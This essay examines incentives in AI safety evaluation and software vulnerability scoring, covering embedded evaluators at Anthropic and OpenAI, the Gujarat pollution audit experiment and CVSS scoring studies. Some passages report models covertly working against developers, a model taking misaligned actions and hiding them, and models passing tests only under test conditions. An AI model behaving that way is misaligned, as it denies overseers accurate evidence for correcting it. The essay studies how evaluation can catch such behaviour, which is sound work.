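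Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which followed on 15 October, said that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture fits the forum's conditions less well because it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help corporate customers adopt Claude.

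METR soon published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI autonomously, and some people called for new regulation. So an evaluator with privileged access was able to publish something alarming. But Anthropic may not have minded the result, since evidence that its models greatly speed up research is also advertising for them.

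OpenAI named its own assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises what each organisation would do, based on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the statements collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it would examine | Announced terms |
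|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Freedom to set priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no payment but free computing, and staff whom OpenAI approves |
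| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication along the way |

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

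Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms also allow redactions of confidential information, but not of findings just because they are unfavourable. Both organisations can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. These terms are better for the public than OpenAI's earlier clause requiring written approval, because readers can at least see that something is missing.

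Two other restrictions could make the published reports more reassuring than the evidence. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of them was much more deceptive than the released models, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would read about it but the public wouldn't. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule covers good and bad news alike, but OpenAI would have more reason to confirm that a safeguard works than that it doesn't. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

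NPR found several researchers who thought the pilot fell far short of Altman's pledge. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, for instance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

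By early December, Apollo, one of the assessors, was in a public dispute with OpenAI over access. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Chen as disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to check.

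Before the pilot began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight. Kalkar and colleagues see tension over publication as a threat to the whole arrangement. Apollo's dispute, though, is over what it may examine, since it has no findings yet for OpenAI to suppress. The dispute also complicates Chan's point about staying on a developer's good side, because Apollo was willing to annoy OpenAI publicly with most of the pilot still ahead. Apollo may have judged that a report based on inadequate access would hurt its reputation more than a quarrel would.

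### The case that alarm pays

The best-known accusation that an AI company profits from alarm came from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A month later, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to run much of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded by accusing people who wanted regulatory capture of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models.

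Amodei replied to the first charge on 21 October 2025. He pointed out that a California transparency law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small competitors with that law, but it doesn't address whether frightening reports help the company in other ways, such as by persuading customers that its models are unusually powerful. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest in the argument, because it had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download.

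Companies also lose money when they act on their own warnings. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was available only to certain customers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has since delayed training its next leading model until at least January 2027. The 2026 dispute over jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 involved the suspension of that model, a more drastic loss for a company that sells access to its models.

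When a company restricts or delays a model it has described as frighteningly capable, that is some evidence that it believes its own warning, since a company that only wanted publicity could issue the warning and sell the model to everyone anyway. It isn't evidence that the warning is correct, because sincere people can misjudge what a model can do. The company may also give up less revenue than it seems to, because a limited release can make a product look exclusive, and a company short of computing power might have had to limit sales anyway.

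Evaluators have a different commercial interest in alarm, because fear of AI can create demand for evaluation. An article in Fortune (2026) predicts that the proposed FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into its own field, with work for engineers, evaluators, auditors and eventually insurers. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the bill would require large developers to be assessed every six months. Illinois has already passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing and is led by Miles Brundage, endorsed the Illinois bill.

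This incentive could reverse once such laws take effect, so that an organisation with a reason to overstate danger in 2026 has a reason to understate it in 2028. Before a law passes, evaluators as a group benefit if legislators are worried. Afterwards, developers have to buy audits whatever the auditors find, and an individual auditor may win more business by being easy to work with.

Alarming results also attract attention, which can help with donors and recruits as well as customers. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) listed near the top a demonstration that language models can deceive their users under pressure, and mentioned coverage by the BBC and Bloomberg. Apollo now also promotes a product, Watcher, on its website. The interviewer Robert Wiblin introduced the conclusion of METR's 2026 risk report as AI models having "the means, the motive, and the opportunity" to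 start "minimal rogue deployments" at all four companies. A listener could easily remember the first phrase and forget the word "minimal".

Any research group would mention press coverage in an annual review, so Apollo's list shows only that it valued the attention and doesn't suggest that the deception result was exaggerated. But a demonstration that a model had behaved honestly would probably have interested fewer journalists, and groups that depend on donations are almost certain to notice this when they choose what to study next.

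### The case that reassurance pays

Developers have an obvious reason to conclude that a model is safe enough to sell. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the tests of biological and cyber capabilities that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published, and argued that the results mostly didn't support the companies' conclusions. His main objection was that the companies usually didn't explain why they took the results as a sign of safety, even though the models often looked capable. They also seldom said what result would have changed their minds.

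OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored near the ceiling on one test and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not crossed that threshold. It didn't explain how it had set the threshold. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance. Readers couldn't tell whether the company considered the model weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

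None of this shows that the models were dangerous, since correct written answers alone are weak evidence of risk. Stein-Perlman objected that the companies hadn't made that argument, so outsiders had to take the conclusion on trust. Stein-Perlman conceded that DeepMind's scores on cyber tests were low enough to suggest safety, although the company hadn't set out its thresholds.

The review also accused companies of underestimating their models by testing them badly. Testers have to draw out what a model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools and enough attempts, and Stein-Perlman listed cases in which better methods had raised the score:

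| Test | Developer's first score | Score with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, Meta's model | 5% | 100%, by outside researchers, on one set of tests |
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, by METR |
| AI research tasks, Google DeepMind's model | About 0.15 | About 0.72, by DeepMind itself, allowing several attempts |

These gaps are large and all point towards understatement. But Stein-Perlman described the examples as cherry-picked, so they can't show how often understatement happens. Anthropic had also said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. And even after the score for Meta's model rose from 5% to 100%, Stein-Perlman thought the model didn't have dangerous cyber abilities. The first test had understated the model's capability, but the conclusion that it was safe was apparently right.

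Developers' later statements answer parts of this criticism. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of outside testing, the company asked subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on versions of its models that would answer any request, and to rate how much the models would help a novice. These ratings assess uplift, which scores on written questions don't, but they are still judgements. When OpenAI released open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst that an attacker could do with them. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Anthropic sometimes chose the less reassuring answer. It decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and imposed stronger safeguards, but concluded that the smaller Sonnet 4 didn't need them.

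A more recent dispute concerns alignment, or whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Anthropic concluded in its risk update on Mythos Preview that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk." A 2026 critique by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, focused on an assumption behind this conclusion, that Anthropic's tests would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model.

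The assumption matters because passing a test is evidence of alignment only to the extent that the test would catch a misaligned model. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and that well-aligned models always pass. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only 30%, a pass lowers it to about 7%, which is a small change. Redwood's critic didn't consider the current assessments crucial, because models of this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The critic therefore disputes how much the assessment proves more than the decision to deploy the model.

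Anthropic admitted some of the weakness in the same update. It reported that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic relied partly on the record of Opus 4.6 and earlier models, which hadn't consistently defied instructions in ordinary use. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's concession that its standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models." A company that cared only about reassuring people would probably have left that out, but the concession applied to future models, and Anthropic kept its conclusion about the present one.

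A test can also lose its value if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous critic, makes this objection to the assessment of Claude 4. If a company releases whichever version passes its tests, every released model will have passed, including any that learned to behave well only under test conditions. This can happen even when every reported result is accurate. Readers could judge the final pass better if developers also said how many earlier versions had failed and what they changed before testing again.

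## Experiments on auditors and severity raters

Testing whether incentives change what evaluators report requires an experiment that varies the incentives and compares the reports with the truth. Economists have run such an experiment on factory pollution audits. Security researchers have measured how accurately and consistently people grade the severity of software flaws, but those graders had no stake in the result.

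### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. Before it began, auditors and plants told them that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that kept the old system and disclosed a price paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, and most of the plants made textiles, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

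The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities. Random assignment left 240 under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four parts:

- The researchers, not the plant, picked the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
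- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

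| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between reported and repeat readings | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The bias ran towards reassurance, which was what the auditors' customers wanted. The new system removed most of it, though not all.

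Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as within the limit when the central fund paid them than when the plant did, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. (When the researchers compared the same firms' reports with the repeat readings, for which they had much less data, the improvement was smaller and could have been chance.)

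Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times over. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

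The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of those plants had a repeat visit, perhaps because the auditors realised that someone might check their work there too.

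### What carries over to AI testing

Many AI evaluations share the main features of the old Gujarat system. The company chooses the assessor, a result over some threshold would be expensive for the company, and outsiders rarely repeat the measurement. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect that these evaluations understate danger, and perhaps that results cluster just below the threshold. Readers could look for this clustering if developers set numerical thresholds in advance and published every score.

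A flat fee is the easiest remedy to copy, and OpenAI says it already pays outside assessors regardless of their results. But Duflo and colleagues argue that fixed pay alone would have left plants free to choose a lenient auditor, and OpenAI still chooses its assessors.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all doing much the same work. Far fewer organisations evaluate AI, and a biosecurity group can't stand in for one that studies deception. An outside body could still randomly assign evaluators within a specialty with several of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit evaluations of AI companies.

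Measurements may be easier to repeat for AI models than for factories. A plant's emissions vary from week to week, but a developer can keep the version of a model that the first team tested. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests without the first team knowing which ones. The developer would have to give both teams the same access and tools, or differences in method would look like bias.

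Paying evaluators for accuracy works best when they report something measurable, such as how often a jailbreak succeeds. It is riskier for severity grades, because if evaluators earn more by agreeing with a second rater, they have a reason to guess the conventional grade, like the experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model who want to look well informed.

The Gujarat experiment also tested only whether auditors understate pollution. The same logic predicts that bounty hunters will exaggerate, but nobody in the experiment stood to gain by reporting pollution where there was none.

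### Grading without a motive

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) examined how much severity grades vary when raters have nothing to gain. The researchers surveyed 196 unpaid volunteers who used CVSS at work and had, on average, more than six years' experience with it. Each volunteer graded one of two sets of four real flaws from short written descriptions, with 97 people grading one set and 99 the other. The researchers chose common types of flaw that experts had told them caused arguments, so a random selection would probably have produced less disagreement.

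Three of the eight CVSS properties were the focus of the study, and participants disagreed about all of them:

- **Attack vector.** One flaw let a booby-trapped PDF take over Google Chrome. Of 99 people, 70 said the attack came over the network and 29 said it was local, because the file ends up on the victim's machine. FIRST's own answer is network for Chrome but local for a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, where 39 people chose network.
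- **User interaction.** Another flaw let an attacker store malicious code on a web page. To 57 of 97 people, the attack required some action by the victim, and 40 disagreed. FIRST counts visiting the page as an action.
- **Scope.** On all five flaws where the researchers analysed this property, about 60% said that the damage stayed within the vulnerable component's security boundary and 40% said that it didn't. With only two possible answers, that is little better than guessing. One participant wrote: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

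These choices can move a flaw between severity bands. FIRST scores the Chrome flaw 8.8, or High. Changing only the attack vector to local lowers the score to 7.8, and changing only the scope raises it to 9.6, which is Critical.

Many participants also didn't know or didn't follow the rules. About 30% had never read the official documentation. According to *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the study's published data, 121 of the 196 said they usually judged a flaw's impact in a realistic scenario, and only 65 said they used the reasonable worst case, as FIRST instructs. A rater who follows FIRST's instructions could therefore seem to most colleagues to be exaggerating.

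The table shows whether the grades in the same data tended to be higher than the official scores, which come from FIRST's examples for the two PDF flaws and from NVD for the rest.

| Flaw | Official score | Graded in a lower band | Same band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious link runs code in a web page (Open edX) | 6.1, Medium | 6 | 49 | 42 |
| Uploaded file runs code in a web page (Open edX) | 5.4, Medium | 4 | 44 | 49 |
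| Server reveals its software version (Cisco) | 5.3, Medium | 15 | 68 | 14 |
| Cookie lacks a protective setting (Synology) | 6.1, Medium | 25 | 46 | 28 |
| Administrator can run database commands (Cisco) | 7.2, High | 25 | 52 | 20 |
| App doesn't check a server's identity (MyPallete) | 7.4, High | 48 | 41 | 10 |
| Booby-trapped PDF (Adobe Acrobat) | 7.8, High | 27 | 65 | 7 |
| Booby-trapped PDF (Google Chrome) | 8.8, High | 26 | 64 | 9 |
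| **All grades** | | **176** | **429** | **179** |

Overall, participants graded flaws too high almost exactly as often as too low. But they graded the Medium flaws too high far more often than too low (133 times against 50), and the High flaws too low far more often than too high (126 against 46). Part of the reason is that a High grade can rise by only one band but fall by three. Someone who sent only the four High flaws for review would have seen mostly reductions and might have accused the original raters of inflation. If they had sent only the Medium flaws, the reviewers would have seemed to be inflating severity.

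The balance between grades that were too high and too low also depends on the official scores being right. A server that reveals its software version, or a cookie without a protective setting, makes other attacks easier but does no damage alone. FIRST's specification gives a flaw with no impact a score of zero, and some participants argued that these two shouldn't count as vulnerabilities at all. Only 16 of the 196 people who graded one of them chose None. If None was the right answer, the official scores for both were too high, and the totals for all eight flaws become 317 grades too high and 136 too low. This study therefore doesn't establish whether CVSS users inflate severity in general, because the result depends on how to treat weaknesses that do no harm by themselves.

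Some participants worked backwards from the score they wanted. One thought that revealing the server's software version deserved a Low, so they chose "physical" as the attack vector to get one, and admitted that the choice was arbitrary. Another was reluctant to say that the leaked details weren't confidential, because that would have made the score zero. Neither had any money at stake, but both adjusted a factual answer to fit an overall impression, and a rater with a motive could do the same.

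Nine months later, 59 of the participants graded two of their original flaws again, along with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the two original flaws in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat grades, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 up and 24 down. The researchers had again favoured flaws that people found hard to agree on, so the usual rate may be lower. Even so, if honest raters overturn their own grades this often, a high rate of overturned grades is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

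### Whether training helps

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared three groups of people who had never scored flaws with version 3 of CVSS: 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with several years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years in the field. After the same introductory lecture, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from their public descriptions. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the answer given by the experts at FIRST who maintain CVSS. They left out the scope metric because those experts disagreed about it.

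The table shows how much lower the odds of a wrong answer were than for the untrained students. (Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct answer, so halving them doesn't quite halve the error rate.)

| Property | Students with security training | Security professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | No clear difference | 42% lower |
| Attack complexity | 42% lower | 41% lower |
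| Privileges required | No clear difference | 28% lower |
| User interaction | No clear difference | 64% lower |
| Confidentiality | 59% lower | 61% lower |
| Integrity | 54% lower | 53% lower |
| Availability | 64% lower | 66% lower |

People who knew more about security clearly scored better, but the professionals decisively beat the trained students only on user interaction, which meant recognising when an attack depended on someone opening a file or visiting a page. This was possibly because they had dealt with such attacks at work.

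The groups came from different universities and workplaces, so training may not explain the whole difference. The evidence on experience is mixed. Among the 13 professionals who described their backgrounds, those with more years in security made fewer errors on user interaction and privileges, while knowledge of attack methods helped with attack vector and complexity. In the larger survey by Wunder and colleagues, years of using CVSS made no detectable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents were more accurate, but all the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation.

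Allodi and colleagues found no general tendency to overstate or understate severity in any group, and most mistakes were only one step away from the experts' answer. Participants tended to overstate the privileges and user interaction that an attack needed, which lowers a CVSS score, and to understate its complexity, which raises it. But all three groups rated flaws in cryptography, and flaws whose public records contained too little information to classify them, as more severe than the experts had. Raters may assume something close to the worst case when a description leaves gaps, as NVD analysts do by policy. If so, AI developers who withhold details of a dangerous finding for safety reasons could unintentionally make it seem more severe.

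### An experiment on what raters stand to gain

The Gujarat researchers changed the auditors' incentives, but their auditors reported measurements rather than severity grades. Wunder's and Allodi's teams studied severity grades but didn't vary the raters' pay, role or liability. Together, the results suggest that a motivated rater would have plenty of room to exaggerate. The Chrome flaw can score from 7.8 to 9.6 depending on two choices that honest practitioners disagree about, so a rater could pick the more profitable answer each time without writing anything colleagues would call false.

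Measuring how far raters use that room would take a new experiment. The organisers could recruit practising testers and give them all the same 20 findings, with the same evidence and scoring guide. Half might be software flaws and half the results of AI tests. The set should run from trivial to grave, since raters can't inflate a finding that already belongs at the top. An independent panel would grade everything beforehand without knowing about the incentives. The organisers would then assign each participant at random to one of these groups, setting the sums so that average pay came out about equal:

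| Group | What the rater stands to gain or lose | Expected effect on grades |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing depends on the grade | None, so this is the baseline |
| Bounty | A bonus for every High or Critical | Higher |
| Repeat business | The developer reads the grades and rehires half the raters | Lower |
| Liability for misses | A deduction for each grave finding graded Low | Higher |
| Liability for false alarms | A deduction for each trivial finding graded Critical | Lower |
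| Accuracy pay | A bonus for matching the panel | Closer to the panel's |

To test whether role affects ratings separately from pay, the organisers could tell half of the flat-fee group that they work for the person who found the flaw, and the other half that they work for the maintainer. People may see a finding from their employer's side even when their pay is fixed.

After submitting their grades, all participants would privately estimate the panel's grades, for a reward based only on accuracy. If the bounty group submitted high grades but gave lower private estimates, the gap would be good evidence of deliberate exaggeration. If their private estimates were also high, the bonus had probably changed their beliefs. The organisers should also record each answer behind a score, because raters with a motive to exaggerate would probably shift most on properties such as scope, where their answers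 would be hard to disprove.

The spread of grades in Wunder's survey gives a rough idea of how many people an experiment would need. With the bands numbered from 0 for None to 4 for Critical, grades for the same flaw had a standard deviation of about 0.8. If each person graded only one flaw, about 150 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of a quarter of a band. If each person graded 20, fewer people would probably be enough.

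The organisers could run a cheaper version of the experiment on AI models, which now rate the severity of flaws, as Claude did in the Temporal case. They could give a model the same evidence each time, change whether it is told it works for a bounty hunter, a maintainer or a regulator, and collect thousands of ratings. The results would apply to those models and instructions, not to human testers.

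In experiments with people, the size of the real stakes would be the hardest thing to reproduce. The Gujarat auditors were earning their living, while a volunteer who loses a small bonus risks much less than a tester who might lose access to a leading developer's models. If small payments changed the grades, that would be a serious warning about larger ones, but larger payments might still matter even if small ones had no effect.

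## Software vulnerability scores compared across databases and bounty programmes

Organisations with very different interests have scored tens of thousands of the same software flaws, and their scores are public. Researchers can use these scores to check predictions about who overstates and who understates severity, although the organisations' motives were not randomly assigned. Working through the CVSS formula once makes the gaps between scores easier to judge, because changing one input can shift a score by more than two points.

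### What one answer is worth

Take a flaw that any attacker on the network can use, with no special conditions, no account and no help from a victim. It gives the attacker full control over the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable component, but the damage stops there. CVSS 3.1 turns each answer into a weight. A full loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability has a weight of 0.56, and the formula combines the three:

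Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

Ease of attack multiplies the weights for network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction:

Ease = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which the formula rounds up to 9.8, or Critical. If the attacker first needs an administrator's account, the weight for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.27, ease falls to 1.23, and the total is 7.11, which rounds up to 7.2, or High. If the attacker needs only an ordinary user's account, the score is 8.8.

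A rater who can't tell what access an attack needs and assumes the worst, as NVD's analysts do, may add 2.6 points to the flaw's severity score and move it from High to Critical.

### NVD and the CNAs on the same flaws

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared NVD's scores with those of every public CNA. By January 2025, both NVD and a CNA had scored 44,180 CVEs under CVSS version 3.1. For 194 of the 266 CNAs involved (73%), the median CVE differed from NVD's assessment on at least one of the eight base metrics.

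Some CNAs almost never disagreed with NVD. Oracle and NVD had 335 flaws in common and differed on at most two of them for any one property. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, was at the other extreme. It differed from NVD on three properties for the median flaw, and the two disagreed about confidentiality on 82% of 4,742 flaws.

A database's own scoring rules can produce gaps of this size without any motive to exaggerate. VulDB's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* explains that the database usually rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability from a memory overflow in Microsoft's Edge browser as low, because most administrators don't use Edge to browse risky sites. If the attack works over the network and only needs the victim to open a page, that rule gives 6.3, or Medium. A rater who assumed that the victim was an administrator would give 8.8, or High.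 VulDB otherwise leans towards higher scores, preferring the remote version of an attack when a local one also exists.

Zhang and colleagues then used regression to estimate how strongly each of four factors was associated with the CNA's score minus NVD's, holding the other three constant. They included only the 26,931 flaws where the two scores differed. The factors were the type of organisation, who had published a score first, whether the CNA and NVD agreed on the type of weakness, and the length of the description.

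They conclude that when scores differ, vendors and CERTs (emergency response teams, often national ones) score about 1.2 points higher than NVD, while research organisations score about 1.1 points lower. The regression doesn't quite support this, because it also has a constant of −1.48, which is roughly the expected gap for an organisation of none of the listed types when NVD scored first. The figures of 1.2 and −1.1 are measured relative to that constant, so it has to be added to each of them to get the gap with NVD.

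| Type of CNA | Difference from other CNAs | Expected gap with NVD if NVD scored first | Expected gap if the CNA scored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Vendor | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Hosted service | +0.4 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Open source | No clear difference | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Bug bounty provider | No clear difference | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Researcher | −1.1 | −2.6 | −1.8 |

(The last two columns come from adding up the published coefficients for an organisation of only one type, ignoring the small effects of description length and weakness type. Some CNAs have several types.)

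On these figures, the expected gaps are all negative, with vendors and CERTs scoring close to NVD and the others scoring a point or more below it. Zhang and colleagues call an earlier finding that NVD generally scores higher than CNAs misleading, but their own constant is consistent with that finding. Averaging the raw gaps for each type would be a simple check.

NVD's policy of assuming the worst when details are missing would produce this pattern. The regression offers some support for that explanation. The CNA's score rises relative to NVD's by about 0.2 points for every hundred words of description, which fits because longer descriptions leave NVD's analysts with fewer missing details.

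The order of publication matters most for research organisations. When they publish first, their expected shortfall relative to NVD shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.8. The paper says they score about 0.8 points above NVD in these cases, but 0.8 is how much the shortfall shrinks.

In a separate regression, for CNAs outside the listed types, the odds that the CNA and NVD scores disagreed at all were about eight times higher when the CNA published first. One possible reason is that some CNAs see NVD's score and adopt it. If so, two matching scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because one may have been copied from the other.

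The factors in the main regression explain only about 12% of the variation in the score gaps, so knowing that a score came from a vendor is little help in judging whether that score is too high. Motives may still be important, because organisation type is only a crude measure of them.

### Why the scorers say they disagree

Zhang and colleagues showed their results to NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts, then grouped the explanations into eight causes, which they illustrated with twelve vulnerabilities. The two most common causes, each applying to five of the twelve, were descriptions with too little detail to justify the score and information that the CNA had but NVD lacked. Other causes included clerical mistakes and ambiguous CVSS rules.

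Two different scores for the same flaw can both be right. A company that distributes Linux with an extra security feature turned on may correctly score a flaw lower than the developers of the vulnerable component do, because the component's other users lack that protection.

None of the eight causes is exaggeration for gain. Its absence is weak evidence that such exaggeration doesn't happen, since an organisation is unlikely to volunteer that it inflates its scores or plays down its own flaws.

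Two analysts who had carried out real attacks provided a better check on two scores. For Dirty Pipe, a flaw in Linux, they gave the same eight answers as NVD. For a flaw in runC, which runs programs in isolated containers, they said that the attacker needed full administrator rights inside the container. NVD and two companies that distribute Linux, Red Hat and Canonical, had all answered that no privileges were necessary. Changing that answer alone lowers NVD's score from 8.6 to 7.7. Two cases can't show how often a working attack would lower a score, but the runC case shows that several organisations can agree on an answer that people with practical experience reject.

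The same organisation may also score apparently identical flaws differently. When Microsoft flaws were grouped by description, weakness type and product, Microsoft's scores were inconsistent in 75 groups and consistent in 84. Some of these flaws may have differed in ways that a standard description left out.

Agreement seems to have improved recently. Zhang and colleagues used a second measure that counts a flaw as agreed if only the CNA scored it. By that measure, the share of CNAs whose median flaw differed from NVD's version fell from 48% before February 2025 to 16% between then and March 2026. Descriptions of ten words or fewer also fell from over 20% of the total to 2.4%, and the researchers suggest better descriptions helped. But the measure would also improve if NVD rescored fewer of the flaws that CNAs had already scored. NIST stopped routinely rescoring flaws in April 2026, so future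 improvements will be even harder to interpret.

### How the gaps fit the predicted motives

In Zhang's results, vendors gave higher severity scores than most other CVE Numbering Authorities, research organisations gave the lowest, and bounty providers showed no clear upward shift. These results don't fit well with the simple expectation that incentives lead software makers to play down their own flaws and researchers and bounty hunters to exaggerate them.

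Vendors may have reasons to score their own flaws high. A high score gets customers to install the fix, and a vendor that understates a flaw may face angry customers after an attack. Vendors also know their products better than NVD does, so some of their higher scores may be more accurate. But a vendor that wanted to look safe could fix a flaw quietly and never request a CVE. That kind of understatement wouldn't appear in the comparison, which covers only published flaws.

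The research organisations in the study are CNAs, which often process other people's reports, so they differ from individual researchers with a finding to promote. Their published score may come after someone has already lowered the severity the finder claimed. The same applies to bounty providers. If a hunter claims Critical and the platform settles on Medium, only the Medium rating reaches the database.

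Bounty providers' odds of disagreeing with NVD about impact were about 2.2 times those of other CNAs for integrity and 5.3 times for availability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hunters may emphasise impact to qualify for rewards. But those odds count differences in either direction. If hunters had pushed the grades up, the providers' overall scores should have risen relative to NVD's. No clear rise appeared, but the data included only four bounty providers, so a moderate rise could easily have been missed.

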